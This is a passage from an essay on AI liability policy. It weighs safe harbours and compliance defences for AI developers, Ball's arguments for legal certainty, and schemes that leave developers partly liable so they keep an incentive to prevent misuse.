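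Whether a safe harbour is a good bargain therefore depends on how well victims can sue without one, which could change. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft bill in October 2026 to make suing AI developers easier. If the bill became law, developers would want a safe harbour more, but the public would give up more by granting one.

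A federal law could reduce companies' own precautions more widely, because most American tort law is state law. If Congress barred lawsuits over AI under state law and set no standard, the developer in the example would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety. If Congress barred those lawsuits but required the certifier's standard, the developer would meet that standard and do no more. The draft bill to override state laws on AI model development would have this effect only if its wording covered lawsuits as well as regulations.

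A complete compliance defence is especially risky when technology changes quickly. A developer might meet a standard from 2027 and discover in 2028 that the required tests miss a new way to misuse its model. Until someone updated the standard, the defence would let the developer ignore the discovery without risking large damages in court. A legislature could address this by withdrawing the protection from any developer that knew about a serious danger and did nothing.

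### The case for legal certainty

Ball has good reasons for wanting to limit lawsuits. Without a clear standard, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would decide how careful a developer should have been. Courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and one bad ruling could hold back the whole industry. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others, struggled to afford or even find insurance because of uncertainty about liability. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money awarded. An American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries passes on an estimated 85% to victims.

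Fear of lawsuits can make a developer less open. A developer is usually negligent only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A developer that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger may therefore keep quiet so it can later argue that nobody could have known. With legal protection, it could disclose the danger so others could work on it. This benefit, which is not in the table, might outweigh some loss of care.

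Ball also compares AI with electricity and telephones. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and he thinks an AI developer should not have to pay for everything people do with its models. But AI developers can do more about misuse than a telephone company can. Anthropic, for example, already screens for requests that seek help with biological weapons. Protecting developers from liability for misuse they could not have prevented does the public little harm, but extending that protection to misuse they could have screened out removes a reason to screen.

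A law can give developers certainty while leaving them partly liable. In the example, the developer keeps paying for the monitoring as long as certification leaves it responsible for more than 40% of the harm. A law could set that share at half, so the developer would know its liability in advance and still gain from doing more than the standard required. Ball's $500 million limit would also work, because a $10 billion disaster would fall outside the protection, giving the developer a reason to prevent it. One practical difficulty, he points out, is that somebody neutral would have to estimate the damage before a lawsuit could begin.
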